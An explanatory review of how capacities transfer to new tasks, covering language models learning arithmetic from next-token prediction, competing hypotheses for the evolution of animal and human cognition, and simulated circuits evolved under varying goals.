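# How models trained on indirect objectives come to handle new tasks

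## Indirect objectives, transfer and what counts as a new task

Training adjusts a machine learning system to raise or lower a single number, which often has no obvious connection with what people later use the system for. A language model, for example, is a large neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its basic training consists of a very long series of these predictions, yet some language models can do arithmetic.

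In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next word. They gave it a few solved sums followed by an unsolved one, and accepted only exact answers. On 2,000 random problems of each kind, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. The two-digit result is weak evidence, because only about 10,000 such pairs exist and the training text may have included many of them. Three-digit addition has about a million pairs, and when the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit problems, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", they found 17. The wrong answers often had a missing carry, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to recall a memorized answer. Newer models do better. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov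 and colleagues (2025) report 98.5% to 100% accuracy for four models without any instruction tuning, though only on three-digit sums that never need a carry.

An *objective* is the quantity that training raises or lowers, which here is prediction error. A *proxy objective* is one that stands in for, or simply differs from, the ability of interest, as prediction error does for someone interested in addition. A *capacity* is anything a system can do, whether or not training scored it directly. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Text contains sums, translations and chess games, so predicting it amounts to practising many tasks at once. "Proxy" can also mean a flawed reward that tracks its designer's target until heavy optimization makes the two diverge. GPT-3's arithmetic, by contrast, shows that training on an objective can build an ability that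 the objective does not specify.

The same vocabulary applies to a program that learns to win games and to animals. In evolution, the objective is reproductive success, and a *selection pressure* is a feature of the environment that makes some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. A separate problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system behaves competently in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers meant to reward.

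### Training a network

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers usually written θ. Training needs a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the current weights are. For a text of T tokens the usual choice is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the whole text. Suppose the text reads "7 + 5 = 12" and the model gave "12" a probability of 0.25. That token contributes 1.39 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it would contribute 0.69, and at certainty nothing. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly downhill,

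θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η a small step size, and then the process repeats on fresh text. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained a fairly small model this way for 98,000 steps, each on 480 passages of 1,024 tokens. Its loss ended near 2.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.5% on the correct token. Nothing in the formula treats a sum differently from a rhyme.

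The first and largest training stage is *pretraining*, usually next-token prediction on a broad corpus, which produces a *base model*. In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers, often with the same loss computed only on the answer tokens.

In reinforcement learning the model has no answer to imitate. It produces a complete answer of its own, a *rollout*, and receives a reward R. When an automatic check supplies the reward, as with a sum whose answer a computer can verify, the method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The gradient of the average reward is

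∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log p(rollout)]

Under this formula, training samples answers and raises the probability of each one in proportion to its reward. The 2021 blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* gives a rough argument that estimating this gradient takes many more rollouts than copying a known good action would, and mentions that OpenAI's team for the video game Dota needed millions of examples in each batch. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a problem on which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the gradient, so the model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can strengthen anything.

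The post instead proposes using supervised learning to train a model on many related tasks, then asking it to do the one left out of training. *Task diversity* is the number of distinct tasks in the training data and how widely they are spread.

### Ways in which a task can be new

Most of the number pairs in GPT-3's addition problems were new to it, as far as the search could show, though it had surely seen addition in training. A test is *out of distribution* when it differs from the training examples in a stated respect, and a claim that leaves the respect unstated is hard to check. Five kinds of difference come up often.

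| What is new | Known from training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The items | other three-digit sums | 347 + 231 |
| The length or difficulty | sums of up to six digits | a nine-digit sum |
| The combination of known steps | adding; looking up a letter's value | b = 17, so what is b + 14? |
| The domain | eggs laid, eaten and sold | ceramic blanks made, tested and sold |
| The rule | 27 + 15 = 42 in base ten | 27 + 15 = 43 in base nine |

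Success along one of these lines is weak evidence of success along the others. New items and new combinations can be easy. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a tiny transformer (the network design behind most language models) on addition that wraps round at 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They withheld about 30% of all number pairs in every form, including forms where a letter stood for one of the numbers, and the network got 99.4% of the withheld cases right. It also got 99.6% right on sums with letters in positions where they had not appeared during training.

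Models can fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned the small model SmolLM-135M on sums of up to six digits. It scored 94.67% within that range, 15.85% at seven and eight digits, and zero at nine and ten. A much larger model trained on up to thirty digits fell from 98.60% within its range to 13.60% just beyond it. The rule of addition was the same for longer sums, but Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the network had to represent longer numerals as well as add them.

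They connect the collapse with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their record fits addition and "quus" equally well, where quus is an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Any finite record fits more than one rule, so which rule a learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Barman and colleagues changed this bias directly by giving another small model, trained on up to twenty digits, labels that marked each digit's decimal column. Accuracy at 23 and 24 digits rose from zero to 34.20%, although the labels contain no procedure for carrying.

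To test transfer to a new domain, researchers had models write a formula for the egg problem and apply it to the ceramic blanks. Over 214 such pairs of problems, two models solved the second problem directly at similar rates (91.6% and 90.2%), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they used the formulas they had written for the first. The direct scores alone would not have shown this difference. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests new rules with two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and separately checks that the model knows which number follows which in each base. Without that check, a wrong answer could mean that the model had not understood the instruction.

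It also matters whether a test is new relative to the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), which covers 619 experiments, includes this distinction in its categories. For example, a sum may be missing from the fine-tuning data but appear many times in the pretraining text. When developers keep their training data private, outsiders often cannot tell whether a test is new to the model.

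### Rival explanations of success

The simplest explanation for success on a new task is that the answer was in the training data. Researchers can search for it, as they did for GPT-3, but they will find only the written forms they thought to look for, and would miss a sum contained in a price list. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that several GPT-type models did better on problems whose numbers were common in the pretraining text. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would a real method that works better on familiar symbols. By contrast, *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) found that performance on addition did not depend on whether the test numbers had appeared in the fine-tuning set. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) isolates memorisation by training a network on the same sums with random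 answers. The network can learn these only by rote, so its progress can be compared with that of a network trained on the correct answers.

A model may handle a new case only because it lies between training examples and the network blends its neighbours. If so, performance should be worse at the edges of the training range. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 10,000 additions and subtractions of single digits in which zero never appeared as an operand or a result, only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models could handle zero. When the researchers withheld each of the other digits in turn, the middle ones were easiest and nine was about as hard as zero. In base eight, the difficulty moved from nine to seven. The network's internal representation of a withheld middle digit also had more close neighbours among the other digits. This fits blending well, but the top digit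 is also the one most involved in carrying, so these results don't separate the two possible causes.

A reusable method should work on any item of the right type, and ideally one can find it inside the network. Correct answers on withheld pairs are not enough to show such a method, because in Exoo and colleagues' experiment every withheld pair had trained neighbours. Their stronger evidence is that the same part of the network did the adding whether a number came directly or through a letter. Run on its own over all pairs, that part was right 99.94% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues looked for something similar in full-sized models and found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. While a model worked on 347 + 231, they replaced the activity of its units group with activity recorded during 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the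 other sum. The separation is only partial, however, since in Llama 3 8B a units swap changed the answer as intended 51% of the time and a tens swap 33%.

Other results are evidence against a single method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b had not learned one general algorithm for addition. A correct answer can also come from a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. And a model may reach the right sum by a method other than the one in its instructions. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step rule for adding five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90.

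The remaining explanation, for models trained further after pretraining, is that this training may have drawn out an ability the base model already had. GPT-3 shows how large this effect can be even without further training. On four-digit sums, it scored 4.0% with no solved examples in the prompt and 25.5% with several. This is *in-context learning*, picking up a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. If someone had raised the score from 4% to 25% by fine-tuning the model, they could easily have reported the gain as a new skill.

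The usual check is to let the earlier model try many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take four problems and two imaginary courses of training, A and B, with these chances per attempt:

| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
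| Problem 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Problem 2 | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Problem 3 | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| Problem 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@20 | 69% | 75% | 100% |

A and B look identical on single attempts. With twenty attempts, we can see that A made the model reliable on problems it could already solve, while B enabled it to solve one it previously could not. Real cases are harder to interpret. A large k rewards guessing when answers are easy to guess, so a model that picks at random on four-option questions gets a pass@20 of over 99%. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the model has no chance of solving a problem, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail twenty times in a row about 36% of the time.

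### Comparisons behind a claim of transfer

Transfer means that earlier training caused some of a model's performance on a new task. A high score on that task is not enough to establish this without knowing how the same network would have performed without the earlier training.

The effect of pretraining can be measured by comparing a pretrained model with the same network trained from random weights. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), pretrained versions of T5, an older language model, needed about a tenth as many examples to master 60-digit addition as the same networks starting from scratch. Pretraining also helped with addition in base 19, which rarely appears online, so the models probably weren't relying on memorized sums. Zeng and colleagues ran the same comparison on their zero problem, mixing a few examples with zero into the training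 set. The pretrained model needed 48.5% fewer of these examples than the randomly initialized one to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%).

The baseline for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is the same model just before that stage, given the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Scores from one stage are a poor substitute for scores from another. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of text and compared their accuracy before and after supervised fine-tuning. Across 20 benchmarks, the average correlation between the two was 0.59 for models with a billion weights and 0.49 for smaller ones, and on some benchmarks the correlation was negative.

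Researchers more easily skip the third comparison, which is with a model given the same amount of training on other data. Almost any extra training can teach a model to answer in the expected format or stop at the right place, and in a before-and-after test those gains would look like effects of the training data's subject matter. Zeng and colleagues partly applied this control. They pretrained one model on text stripped of mathematical symbols and another on the same amount of ordinary text, and neither could handle zero without examples. But the 48.5% saving comes from comparing the stripped-text model with a network that had no pretraining. The stripped text also kept its number words, since the filter turned "100%" into "one hundred percent". The saving is therefore a fair measure of what pretraining did, but it is still unknown how much of it came from language in general rather than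 from number words or simply from long training on any structured data.

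## How general cognition evolved in animals under several pressures

In 1921, people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. By 1949, observers had recorded the habit in hundreds of places across England, Wales and Ireland, according to Lefebvre's *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (2013). The birds' ancestors had never encountered milk bottles, so the abilities the tits used to open them had evolved for other reasons.

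Since the 1970s, most biologists have looked for those reasons in the demands that animals' ancestors faced. An animal that has to handle rivals, find scattered food or survive unpredictable winters may do better with flexible behaviour than with fixed habits, and the same flexibility also helps with new problems such as milk bottles. Biologists have had difficulty showing which demands mattered and whether the resulting ability is general.

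### The proposed pressures

In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, Nicholas Humphrey noted that apes could solve difficult problems in the laboratory, though finding food in the wild seemed to require much less intelligence. He proposed that they needed their intelligence to deal with each other, an idea known as the *social intelligence hypothesis*. A group member has to keep track of relationships, choose partners and anticipate rivals who are doing the same, so when one animal becomes cleverer, the others face harder problems. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) credits Humphrey's essay with starting the research, though Alison Jolly and others had published the idea earlier.

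Robin Dunbar made the hypothesis testable in the 1990s by comparing species. Monkey and ape species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. In birds, other researchers have linked large brains to long-term pair bonds. If social life is the cause in both cases, group size only roughly measures how demanding that life is.

The *ecological intelligence hypothesis* is that cognition evolved in response to the demands of foraging. Leaves are everywhere, but fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a monkey that remembers where and when to look will eat better. Spider monkeys, which live mainly on fruit, have larger brains for their size than leaf-eating howler monkeys. DeCasien, Williams and Higham tested the idea in 2017 on more than 140 primate species. After controlling for body size and shared ancestry, they found that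 diet predicted brain size and their social measures did not. However, fruit also supplies more usable energy than leaves, so the same pattern would appear if a better diet simply provided the energy a large brain needs.

A third proposal is that changeable environments select for larger brains. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared brain size in 1,217 species with how much plant growth varied across each species' range. The researchers measured brain volume by filling 4,744 museum skulls with lead shot, and estimated the variation in plant growth from 15 years of satellite data. Birds that stayed all year in more variable places had larger brains for their body size, while migrants, which leave before winter, had smaller ones. Environmental variation explained only 4% of the differences in brain size across all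 resident species, but 44% among owls. The reconstructed family tree fits the idea that brains grew after lineages moved into seasonal regions, though the researchers could not rule out that the lineages which settled there already had large brains.

The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* combines social life and foraging by attributing the extreme size of the human brain to the benefits of learning skills, such as how to get food, from other people (McElreath, *Sizing up human brain evolution*, 2018). In 2007 Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better on tasks that involved copying a solution or understanding what someone meant. This suggests that humans begin with an advantage in learning from others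 and that much of the later gap between humans and apes comes from what humans learn. The comparison was not quite even, because the experimenters were human and so only the children were tested by their own species.

A 2018 computer model by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated the evolution of animals that could discover useful knowledge themselves or copy it from others. A bigger brain held more knowledge but took more resources to maintain. Knowledge also let the environment support more animals, so there were more to copy from. Brain size, group size and copying often rose together, so the correlation Dunbar found between brain size and group size could arise without animals competing to outwit each other. A runaway increase in brain size like the human one required narrower conditions, including very accurate copying.

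### Why comparisons between species disagree

Researchers who analyse similar data keep reaching different conclusions about brain size. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes work by Powell and colleagues in which brain size correlated with diet, home range and activity period but not with group size. Grabowski and colleagues then published *Both diet and sociality affect primate brain-size evolution* in 2023. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind had already studied such inconsistencies in *Whatever you want* (2019).

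Some of the disagreement comes from which brain measure researchers choose. Lefebvre counted up to 26 in the primate literature, from whole-brain mass to the ratio of one region to another. The results also depend on which other variables researchers include. Even a stable correlation would not settle the cause. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that a species that had evolved a larger brain for an unrelated reason might then be able to live in larger groups or harsher places.

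Testing behaviour lets researchers compare species' abilities without using brain size as a proxy. In 2014 MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species two tests, which *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes. In one test, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder before the experimenter replaced it with a transparent one. The animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across species. Group size was not a strong predictor, but species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates.

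This evidence for the foraging side has since weakened. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that the sample contained very few birds, and absolute brain size may predict performance poorly across distantly related groups. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds performed like great apes on this kind of task, despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports strong results from a songbird too. A reanalysis of the moved-food test in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) found that only monkeys and apes beat chance, but it compared them with just three bird species and six species of lemur-like primates, too few to show that the others lack the ability. Stopping a useless reach, as these tests require, is also much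 simpler than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is what many researchers mean by self-control.

Comparing individuals of one species avoids many of the differences that confound comparisons between species. Ashton and colleagues gave four cognitive tasks to wild Australian magpies living in 14 groups of three to twelve birds. Birds in larger groups did better, and differences in food intake, body size or fear of new objects could not explain the link. Females with higher scores also reproduced more successfully. When the team tested young magpies 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, the link with group size emerged only as the birds got older. This suggests that group size affects how a bird's cognition develops, but it does not yet show that living in large groups selected for better cognition over generations.

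### Specialised modules or a general ability

The four tasks required the magpies to resist an impulse, learn an association, reverse it and remember a location. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, which bears on a long-running dispute about how animal minds work. For many years, the dominant view in evolutionary psychology was that minds consist mostly of *modules*, each shaped by its own recurring problem. A module is a mechanism specialised for one kind of problem, such as learning a song or, in a newly hatched chick, recognising its mother.

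Lefebvre reports a counterargument from Chiappe and MacDonald. Selection can build a module only for a recurring situation, such as winters that kill birds that store food badly. Innovation deals with new situations, so it seems to need a *domain-general* ability, meaning one that works on many kinds of problem. But an animal may be able to solve a new problem with a movement it already uses, which weakens the argument. Tits, for example, tear bark to reach insects, and tearing the cap off a milk bottle is a similar movement.

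A more direct approach is to give animals a battery of tests and look for a *general factor*, usually written *g*. The researcher puts all the scores on a common scale, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between animals. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, give the usual criteria: every test contributes positively, and the sum explains more than 30% of the variance. In the simplest case, where each pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share explained is

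share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four unrelated tests the formula gives 25%, and a correlation of only 0.07 between them raises this to 30%. A correlation of 0.2 gives 40%, which is about what Lefebvre reports for batteries given to humans and other mammals. So a general factor of respectable size can come from quite weak correlations and leave most of the variation unexplained. Health, hunger or boldness could also raise an animal's scores on every test at once.

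Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) looked for a general factor across primate species instead of individuals. They used published reports of five abilities (innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food) and three lifestyle measures (diet breadth, fruit-eating and group size). If primates had separate social and technical intelligences, deception and social learning should have clustered with group size, and tool use with diet. According to Lefebvre, all five abilities fell on one component and the three lifestyle measures on another. Deaner and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from nine types of laboratory task in 24 primate genera, so biased field reports are less likely to explain the pattern.

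The field reports are very uneven. Chimpanzees account for 60% of the primate innovations in the database, and although the researchers corrected for how much each species had been studied, a few lineages strongly influence the result. A factor found across species also doesn't establish that any one animal has a general ability. Chimpanzees could lead on all five measures because five separate mechanisms had improved in their lineage.

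van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, found a way to set the two views against each other. If short-term memory is a specialised adaptation, it should be best in species whose way of life demands it. If it belongs to a general ability, it should follow overall brain size. They used results from 421 animals of 41 species, which had to pick the one cup out of three that hid a reward after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. An earlier analysis had found no link between scores and eleven measures of lifestyle, including diet, group size and home range. Brain size did predict scores, weakly in the full sample and strongly in the eleven species with at least ten animals tested.

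The result supports a general ability, though perhaps not general memory. Larger-brained species did better even with no delay, and their scores fell about as fast as other species' scores as the delay grew. They may have been better at paying attention to the cups.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik argued in a 2017 review that rodents and primates show general intelligence. They also explained why many adult skills look like modules. An animal may acquire a skill through general learning and then practise it until it becomes fast and automatic, so a specialised adult skill doesn't prove that the animal inherited a specialised ability. Critics can point to species in which scores on different tests don't rise together. In Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays, birds that learned a rule quickly were slower to reverse it. Rochais and colleagues tested 143 wild striped mice before the dry season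 and recorded which survived. Survival was associated with problem-solving and impulse control but not with a composite intelligence score, so selection may not act on a general factor even where one exists.

### Calculating the growth of the human brain

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models the growth of one female from birth rather than relying on correlations. At each age she divides her energy between her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the researchers took how much from measurements. But it also lets her learn and remember skills, which she uses to meet four kinds of challenge and so get more energy. The researchers varied how often each kind occurred.

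| Challenge | Example | Effect of a larger share on adult brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | foraging alone | increases it |
| Cooperative | foraging with a peer | decreases it |
| Between individuals | outwitting a peer | can go either way, but bodies end up too small |
| Between groups | two peers against two others | usually decreases it |

Cooperation shrinks the brain because each partner can rely on the other's skills and spend less energy on her own. Competition can start an arms race, but energy then becomes so hard to get that growing a large brain and body is no longer worthwhile, and the best strategy is to reproduce early.

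The model most closely matched a modern woman's brain and body when about 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% were between groups, with no competition between individuals. These percentages show how often each challenge occurs in the model, not how much each contributed to human brain growth. The cooperative challenges make the modelled brain smaller than it would otherwise be.

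Human-sized brains also required *weakly diminishing returns* of learning, meaning that each new skill had to remain useful even to someone who already had many. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could provide this, since a person surrounded by accumulated knowledge always has something useful left to learn. But the model does not include culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative. He also notes that a model built to explain human brains has no clear bearing on the intelligence of other species.

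According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, twelve of the model's 26 parameters came from measurements. The modellers set five others by hand until the growth curves looked roughly right, and chose the share of each kind of challenge that best fit adult brain and body size. With that much freedom to adjust the model, matching those two sizes is not a severe test. The model also gets much of the timing of childhood and adolescence right, which is stronger evidence, though not fully independent of the hand-tuning.

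The model also gives each individual at most one ally. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled larger groups and found a bigger role for conflict. If n members each make an effort x, their combined effort is n^α · x, where α is their ability to collaborate. Eight members with α = 1 achieve eight times what one would, but with α = 0.5 they achieve only 2.8 times as much. A group working against nature has to reach a fixed level of effort, and when everyone does very little, an improvement in collaboration doesn't help enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A group competing with other groups only has to do better than they do, so small improvements help at once. Gavrilets concludes that collaborative ability probably evolved first through conflict between groups. That is compatible with the 2018 result, because collaborative ability and brain size are different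 traits, but it shows how much these answers depend on the modeller's assumptions.

The 2018 model calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the path there, starting from the brain and body sizes of australopithecines, early relatives of humans. He assumed a population of females who reproduce by cloning, with the same chance of survival at every age. Their fertility depends only on the number of mature follicles in their ovaries, the structures that release eggs. Follicle count is therefore the only trait under direct selection. Brain size at age a changes according to

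change = ι · Σ C(a, j) · S(j)

where the sum runs over all ages j. S(j) is the strength of selection on follicle count at age j, C(a, j) is how far inherited differences in brain size at age a go together with differences in follicle count at age j, and ι measures the supply of mutations. If C is zero at all ages, the brain stays the same size however strong the selection on follicles. If C is positive, selection for follicles carries the brain along with it.

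In the model, C was positive for follicles late in life. A mutation that directs more energy to the young brain leads to more skill. That skill brings in more energy, some of which goes into follicles years later. Adult brains evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg with no direct selection for brain size.

Even with "no direct selection" on brain size, a larger brain helps its owner to reproduce by feeding her better, and this counts as an indirect effect in the model. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the absence of direct selection follows necessarily from the assumptions about survival and fertility. If clever females also escaped more predators, brain size would come under direct selection. The model does show that human-sized brains could have evolved without direct selection. The match with fossils is mixed. The simulated *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained early human,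 reaches its final brain size too soon, and the brain size of the simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles.

### Old capacities in new uses

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a *spandrel*. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word from architecture in 1979. Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form when a builder sets a dome on arches. Artists may fill them with mosaics, but they exist because of the arches. Similarly, a biological trait can be useful without having evolved for that use.

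In 1982, Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term *exaptation* for a feature that evolved for one function, or for none, and later took on another. Their best-known example is feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. Selection may then improve the feature for its new role, so most complex organs have a history of both adaptation and exaptation. The term is useful for describing that history, but it doesn't help predict which old feature will serve a new task or how well.

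Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so humans have had little opportunity to evolve a brain area specifically for reading. Yet written words activate nearly the same small area on the underside of the left side of the brain in people who read quite different scripts. In 2007 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen suggested that learning to read takes over a circuit that evolved for recognising objects, a process they called *neuronal recycling*. Unlike exaptation, it happens within a single lifetime, each time someone learns to read.

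If the hypothesis is right, the old circuit should leave traces in the new skill. Object recognition largely ignores left and right, because a cup is the same cup from either side, and children learning to write often confuse b with d. Reading should also compete with older uses of the same tissue. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues compared literate and illiterate adults and found that in readers this area responded more to written words and somewhat less to faces. However, blind people who read Braille by touch activate the same area, so its connections to language regions may matter as much as its original role in vision.

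### The debate in 2025

In 2025, Leadbeater and Thornton edited a Royal Society journal's theme issue on how selection shapes animal minds. Their paper *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025) rejects the division between social and ecological intelligence that had organised the field since the 1970s. Wild animals face social and ecological problems at once, and may use the same skill for both. Schwob and colleagues, for example, compared despotic rhesus macaques with the more tolerant Barbary macaques and found no difference in social cognition. They suggest that both species can work out what others see, and that rhesus macaques may use this to steal food and Barbary macaques to coordinate friendly contact.

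Several contributors also doubt that flexible behaviour needs a human-like general intelligence. Lotem and Halpern start from simple associations between things an animal perceives together. Selection adjusts what the animal notices, how readily it forms links and how long they last, so the same basic process can produce very different minds. Lind and Jon-And argue that a chimpanzee can learn to crack nuts without representing the sequence of actions as a whole. Each step leads to a situation that the animal has come to find rewarding, and that situation prompts the next step.

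Little direct evidence shows that selection currently favours cleverness. Madden and colleagues reviewed studies that compared individual animals' test scores with their survival, breeding or foraging success, and 70% of these found no effect. Small samples, noisy tests or drawbacks that cancel out the benefit of cleverness could explain this.

The issue also includes a clear case of an enlarged brain region that improved one ability but not another. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and remember routes between distant plants. Their mushroom bodies, the part of an insect's brain most involved in learning, have expanded greatly, and they have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies. Hodge and colleagues tested them on smells and found no advantage. A likely reason, according to Leadbeater and Watrobska, is that different cells in the mushroom bodies handle sight and smell,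 so growth in the cells for one sense need not improve the other.

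## Training under several changing goals, 2005 to 2026

In a computer, biologists can evolve one population under a single fixed goal and another under several, then test how each handles a new goal. This kind of controlled comparison isn't possible for *Heliconius* or the primates, because biologists cannot rerun their history with one selection pressure removed.

### Circuits evolved under goals that share parts

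Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published an early experiment of this kind in 2005, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit's genome was a string of bits that specified its wiring. Its fitness was the share of possible inputs for which it gave the right answer, and fitter circuits left more copies, with occasional mutations.

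The circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and the researchers alternated between two goals:

G1 = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G2 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goal switched every 20 generations, in runs of thousands of generations. The two goals require different answers for eight of the 16 possible input combinations, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal is right only half the time after a switch. But both goals use the same two XORs, so a circuit that computes them separately only has to change how it combines the results. Goals that change over time but share sub-problems are called *modularly varying goals*.

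When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits usually developed tangled wiring. Under alternating goals they became *modular*, with many connections within groups of gates and few between groups. Two groups each computed one XOR, and a third combined the results. Kashtan and Alon found the same in small neural networks. According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), modularity declined once the goals stopped changing, and switching between random goals did not produce it.

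Evolution under a fixed goal favors non-modular circuits because they far outnumber modular ones and usually work better, as *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because there is nearly always some new connection between modules that would raise fitness.

Changing goals also sped up evolution. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) reported in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that the speedup was greater for harder goals. They suggest that each switch pushes the population off a mediocre solution where it would otherwise get stuck. For example, a circuit that always outputs 0 scores 75% on G1 but only 25% on G2.

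Modular goals alone may not be enough to produce modular structure. In the model described in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, they did so when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when mutations added a random number to it. Multiplying a number close to zero leaves it close to zero, so a connection that has almost disappeared tends not to come back.

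### Adapting to goals a population has never met

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether circuits evolved under changing goals adapt faster when the goal changes again. After a switch, populations evolved under one fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt as populations evolved under changing goals, and needed about five times as many mutations. But the second group had already evolved under these particular goals, so the comparison mainly measures memory of them.

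The researchers found that the circuits stored that memory in a few positions in the genome, which acted as switches. A single mutation at one of them could turn a whole module from one function to another. The populations accustomed to changing goals were also less genetically varied than the others, so their speed came from how each genome was organised and not from having many different individuals to select from.

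To test generalisation, the researchers used new goals of the form

u(x, y, w, z) = f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

which covers any goal that handles x and y together, handles w and z together, and then combines the two results. Some goals put familiar sub-problems into new combinations. Others contained a sub-problem the population had never met, such as AND in place of an XOR. The researchers also repeated the experiment with RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape depending on its sequence, with target shapes as the goals. They started populations with half their members from each kind of history and recorded whose descendants took over.

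| New goal | Logic circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of familiar parts | varied history won about 75% of runs | varied history won about 68% |
| One unfamiliar part | varied history won about 70% | no significant difference in speed of adaptation |
| Random function | even | – |

Earlier training on varied goals gave no advantage on random functions, which do not split into parts in this way. Training on goals that changed at random usually prevented the circuits from finding any good solution. In a few cases, two unrelated goals happened to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations evolved to switch between those two goals but did not adapt well to anything else.

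When the researchers fixed the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits' capacity for useful change fell sharply within a few tens of generations.

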